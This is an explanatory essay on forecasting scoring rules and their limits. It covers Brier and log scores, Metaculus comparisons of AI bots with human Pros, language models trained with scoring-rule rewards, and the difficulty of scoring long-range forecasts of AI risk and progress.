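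Putting a floor under the score is different from limiting the forecast. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to search for news and make forecasts. They mostly used the Brier score as the reward, but they also considered a log score with a floor, where a model that gave less than 0.1% to what happened received the score for 0.1%. They proved that this score is not proper. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.05%. If the event happens, a forecaster who says 0.05% and one who says 0% get the same score, because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, the one who said 0% gets a perfect score and the honest one gets slightly less, so saying 0% is the better strategy.

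The floor even affects forecasters whose beliefs are above it. With a floor of 0.1%, someone who believes the chance is 0.2% expects a score of −0.0144 from saying so and −0.0138 from saying 0%. Saying 0% gives a better expected score to anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27%.

A forecaster on Metaculus does best by reporting their true belief, or the closest forecast allowed if that belief falls outside the platform's limits. For a belief of 0.05%, the closest is 0.1%. The limits lose information about very small probabilities, but they don't reward exaggeration, because nobody can report 0% and get a perfect score.

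### How rankings change with the rule

Merkle and Steyvers compared rankings of ten volunteers who answered the same 21 questions about world events. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. One person ranked third under the Brier score but last under the log score, because they tended to make extreme forecasts and some were wrong. The person ranked first under the log score was fourth under the Brier score. Always forecasting 50% takes no skill, and eight of the ten did better than that under the Brier score, but only three did under the log score.

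Ten people and 21 questions are a very small sample, and earlier researchers had usually found that the popular scoring rules produced similar rankings. Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the crowd's average forecast, which beat just over 80% of them under both rules.

That figure fell to 53% under a different strictly proper rule, which punishes missed events much more than false alarms. The crowd's average was good at predicting that things would stay the same but did badly when they changed. The Brier and log scores both give a missed event the same penalty as an equally confident false alarm, so someone who mainly wants to avoid missing a catastrophe may prefer a rule that punishes misses more.

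### Metaculus's Pros against bots

Metaculus mostly compares forecasters by their Peer scores. A Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the others on the same question. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40% and the event happens, their Peer scores are 49, 6 and −55. The scores on a question always add up to zero. Forecasting honestly remains the best strategy, because forecasters can't change the scores of the people they are compared with.

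Peer scores largely correct for difficulty, since a hard question lowers everyone's log score. But they also depend on how well the other forecasters do, and Metaculus warns that a good score among bots does not mean the same as a good score among the site's human users.

Metaculus compares bots with humans using a head-to-head score, 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities (or, for numeric questions, the probability densities) that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did.

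A team of ten human Pros competes against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on separate questions, so a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In the spring 2026 contest, the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

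| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | (p = 0.935) |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no steady improvement. The gap then nearly closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The spring confidence interval is less than half as wide as the previous one, with about as many questions (99 against 93), so the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike.

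The summer result, which Wilson reported on December 1, is even closer to zero, but it doesn't show that the teams are equal. A p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 implies a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could plausibly be up to six points in either direction. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). The Pros still have an advantage as individuals, but it is shrinking. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

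The spring result also shows how much the average score depends on the size of each win. According to Metaculus, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, so the average scores were nearly equal. If each team had an even chance of winning each question, wins would be split that unevenly only about 1% of the time.

Some of the bots' larger gains came on numeric questions, where they led by 3.5 points. On the 63 yes/no questions, the kind ForecastBench uses to compare forecasters, the Pros led by 2.5 points. Metaculus cautions that these samples are small. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors.

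The Forecasting Research Institute found likely parity using Brier scores and different questions. The two projects now agree, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of scoring rule.

### Training the same model under different rules

Using a scoring rule as a training reward may change the forecasts themselves, as well as their ranking. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, using the log score, the Brier score and three other strictly proper rules as rewards. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made it more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored above the average of the eight.

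The table shows results on the 965 test questions. Calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across ten bins of forecasts.

| Reward used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| A rule that emphasizes forecasts near 50% | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 |
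| None (untrained model) | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 |

The log-trained copy had the best log score and calibration error of all, and the Brier-trained copy had the best Brier score. But their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, and each result comes from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three new copies under each of these two rules, the log-trained copies had a slightly better average even on Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. The individual runs overlapped, so neither rule has a reliable advantage in accuracy.

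The kinds of error differed more consistently. Under the bias-information-noise model, the log-trained copies had less bias and noise, while the Brier-trained copies made better use of information. This could matter to developers who combine several forecasts, since averaging removes noise but can't add information. When the researchers took the median of five forecasts from each of the original copies, the Brier-trained copy did better on both scores, with a log score of −0.503 against −0.505.

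The experiment can't show which reward is better for rare events. More than a quarter of the test events happened, and the researchers raised any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it.

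## The case that neither score can yet judge long-range forecasts about AI

The Brier and log scores can judge a forecast only once its outcome is known. The AI questions that matter most, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, don't have an outcome yet, and some may never have one that anyone can score. These questions also use vague terms. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, mentions a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). People who take this position can accept that both scores work well for elections and stock prices, but argue that neither can yet be used to decide whose long-range AI forecasts to trust.

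### Forecasts of human extinction

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, counts 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. FRI offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

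According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with median estimates for extinction caused by AI of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

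Suppose AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the experts gave it 97%, a ratio of only 1.03. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then favor the superforecasters' by 50.7% to 49.3%. It would take about 112 independent results like this to reach odds of 20 to 1. If AI does cause extinction, the experts will have given that outcome about eight times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but no one will be alive to score the forecasts.

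This also undermines the incentive to be honest, because the Brier and log scores are proper only if both outcomes count. If only a "no" can be scored, forecasters do best by saying 0%, whatever they believe. Sempere describes a similar problem with good outcomes, where a prize for correctly predicting that AI will bring unimaginable wealth is worth little to a winner who already has that wealth.

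The forecasts may depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public, FRI found that asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since the experts had mostly thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be about as large as the two groups' disagreement over AI. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously.

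### The first 38 settled questions

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions had settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on those 38. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant.

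Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

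On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and a log score of −3.77, while the experts have 0.84 and −2.45. Both rules favor the experts, and the log gap of 1.32 is about 50 times the gap that would result if the AI extinction question resolved "no" in 2100. A single surprising result can therefore be much more informative than decades without the forecast event.

The product of the experts' probabilities for all four outcomes is about 65 times the superforecasters'. That figure overstates the evidence because the four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. A forecaster who misjudged that improvement would probably have got all four wrong.

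On climate technology, the superforecasters expected less progress than the experts and were more accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The overall parity between the groups therefore combines questions on which expecting slow change improved accuracy with AI questions on which it did not.

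Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Sempere warns that predicting no change works well only until a change occurs. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 55% chance of 30 years without one, during which a forecaster who always says 0% will score better than one who correctly says 2%.

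The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. Track records so far therefore give no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%. Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions, because luck has a large effect on a record of 38 questions and could hide a modest link. But nobody knows the true risk, so even a strong correlation would show only whether more accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates.

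More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Solved problems and unsettled questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly collects forecasts from a group that had 339 experts at its launch, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecasts from August and September 2025 as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

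A year later, AI had produced solutions to two of them. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the community behind the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof.

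Neither result settles the Forecasting Research Institute's question. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute must accept the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

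The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly settle no, even though AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Mayland had given yes a 2% chance because of the two-year rule. That forecast will get a better Brier score than the experts' 10% (0.0004 against 0.01), and Mayland deserves the better score for having read the rules. But someone who said 2% because they thought AI was far from solving such a problem will get the same score. Some panelists gave low forecasts for that reason, arguing that language models lacked the necessary creativity.

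The outcome of the 2030 question may depend on how fast journals and the Clay Institute work. If it resolves yes, the experts' 20% will have a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will have 0.36. If acceptance comes a few months too late, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16. The institute took seven years to recognize the only solution it has accepted, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends an "unhurried" evaluation of the new solutions.

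Zvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". A related Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median of December 2035 but only 17 forecasters. It also requires a peer-reviewed proof by an AI "operating independently", which may exclude a proof found together with a mathematician, so its median was not a forecast of when AI would help to find a proof.

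### Why early results are skewed

A question such as "Will AI do X by the end of 2030?" can settle yes at any time but usually can't settle no until the deadline. Suppose someone asks 100 such questions at the start of 2026, each with a 30% chance of settling yes, and that chance is spread evenly over the five years. After two years, about 12 will have settled, all yes. On those questions, a forecaster who correctly said 30% every time has a Brier score of 0.49, while one who said 90% every time has 0.01. Once all 100 have settled, their scores are 0.21 and 0.57. The log score is skewed in the same way.

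The Olympiad question has this problem because it asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could settle only after that happened. News of AI overtaking forecasts is skewed too, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low at any time during the year, but too high only when the year is over. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The median forecast was clearly too low, although the test had only 15 problems.

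Analysts can avoid the skew by counting only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early. For questions with deadlines in 2040 or 2100, that means waiting until then.

Early settling can also reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, studied Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier scores up to the day a question settled. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open until the end of the year.

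A forecaster says *q* for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, only those two weeks count, and the score is (1 − *q*)². If it doesn't, the two weeks are averaged with 50 weeks of perfect scores, which gives (2/52)*q*². The expected score is therefore

0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52)*q*².

The expected score is lowest when *q* is about 74%, although the true chance is 10%. It is 0.026 at 74%, against 0.081 for the honest forecast of 10%. One forecaster on a similar platform openly reasoned this way about a question on antitrust lawsuits against technology companies. A yes would bring a lot of points soon, while a no was probably five years away, when the forecaster would no longer care.

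Metaculus solves this by averaging scores over the whole period until the scheduled closing date, counting any time after an early settlement as zero. In the example, the first two weeks then make up 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, so 10% is the best forecast again. But forecasters get little credit for being right about something that happens early. An 80% forecast earns 68 points on Metaculus's Baseline score if the answer is yes, but only about 7 if a five-year question settles yes after six months.

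Metaculus's remedy removes the incentive to exaggerate, but a record of settled questions is still skewed because overconfident forecasts on open questions have not yet been penalized.

The flaw also affected the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA but that other participants voted against fixing it. Sempere and Lawsen argue that the project would have won even if the flaw had improved its results by 10% to 20%, because its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

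### Track records on AI questions

Good scores on general questions would be more useful if they carried over to questions about AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 69 settled questions from an AI-only tournament. Metaculus's combined forecast had an average log score of 0.70 on these questions, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. On this scale, higher is better, and 0 is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0.

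The gap shows that a site's overall score is a poor guide to its AI forecasts. It doesn't prove that the crowd was worse at forecasting AI, because the AI questions may have been harder. On 11 numeric questions from an earlier AI series, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77.

Prieto also found that the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, which is encouraging, but two years is still short. The analysis ended in June 2023 and covered only human forecasters. The recent findings that AI systems match superforecasters and Pros come from questions on many topics, so they don't show how well these systems forecast developments in AI.

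Some evidence about longer periods comes from subjects other than AI. Sempere cites a study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and had a Brier score of 0.07. That score may not show skill, because always forecasting the base rate would give the same score if the events happened about 7.6% of the time. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found that nobody has good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones.

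### Substitutes for outcomes

Researchers have tried several ways to judge long-range forecasts before their outcomes are known. The most direct is to find short-range questions whose answers should change people's long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. A concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and a skeptical group gave 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their beliefs the most, and expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

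In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two camps expect the same things by 2030, the outcomes can't show which is right about 2100. Short-range questions help only where forecasters disagree, as superforecasters and experts did about the Olympiad.

Conditional questions make the link explicit. A forecaster might give a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI reaches some milestone by 2030, and 1% if it doesn't. The answers show which events would change the forecaster's mind, and whether their overall forecast is consistent with the two conditional ones. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and only one of the two conditions will come true. Sempere points out that a high forecast may also lead people to prevent the disaster, and nobody can settle what would have happened if they had done nothing.

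Reciprocal scoring doesn't use the outcome. Forecasters predict the median forecast of another skilled group and score better the closer they get. The idea is that if the other group is well informed and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its answer is to think hard about the question itself. FRI tested a version of this in the 2022 tournament and found that the people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk.

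That finding is weak evidence that the risks are low, because forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Someone who in 2022 believed that AI had a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, but guessed that the superforecasters' median would be about 2%, would have expected to score best under reciprocal scoring against that group by answering 2%. Once AI won gold, an honest 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.49, while the 2% answer would have had a worse score of 0.96. Reciprocal scoring works only as well as the group used as the standard, and the superforecasters predicted AI progress poorly.

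Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of a panel question that asked for such a prediction, as discussed in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Self-resolving markets use a similar idea. People forecast one after another, and the organizer pays the earlier forecasters according to how well their probabilities match the last forecast. Forecasters do best by being honest if everyone expects the last forecaster to be honest and well informed. But they can also do well if they all give the same wrong probability, and the organizer can't detect this without an outcome.

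The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now asks its panel a question that the panelists' own opinions will settle. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. FRI defines AGI in detail, including how much of people's work it must do better than they do and at what cost, but panelists could still misjudge whether a system meets the definition. If most of them do, forecasters who predicted the mistake will get the best scores.
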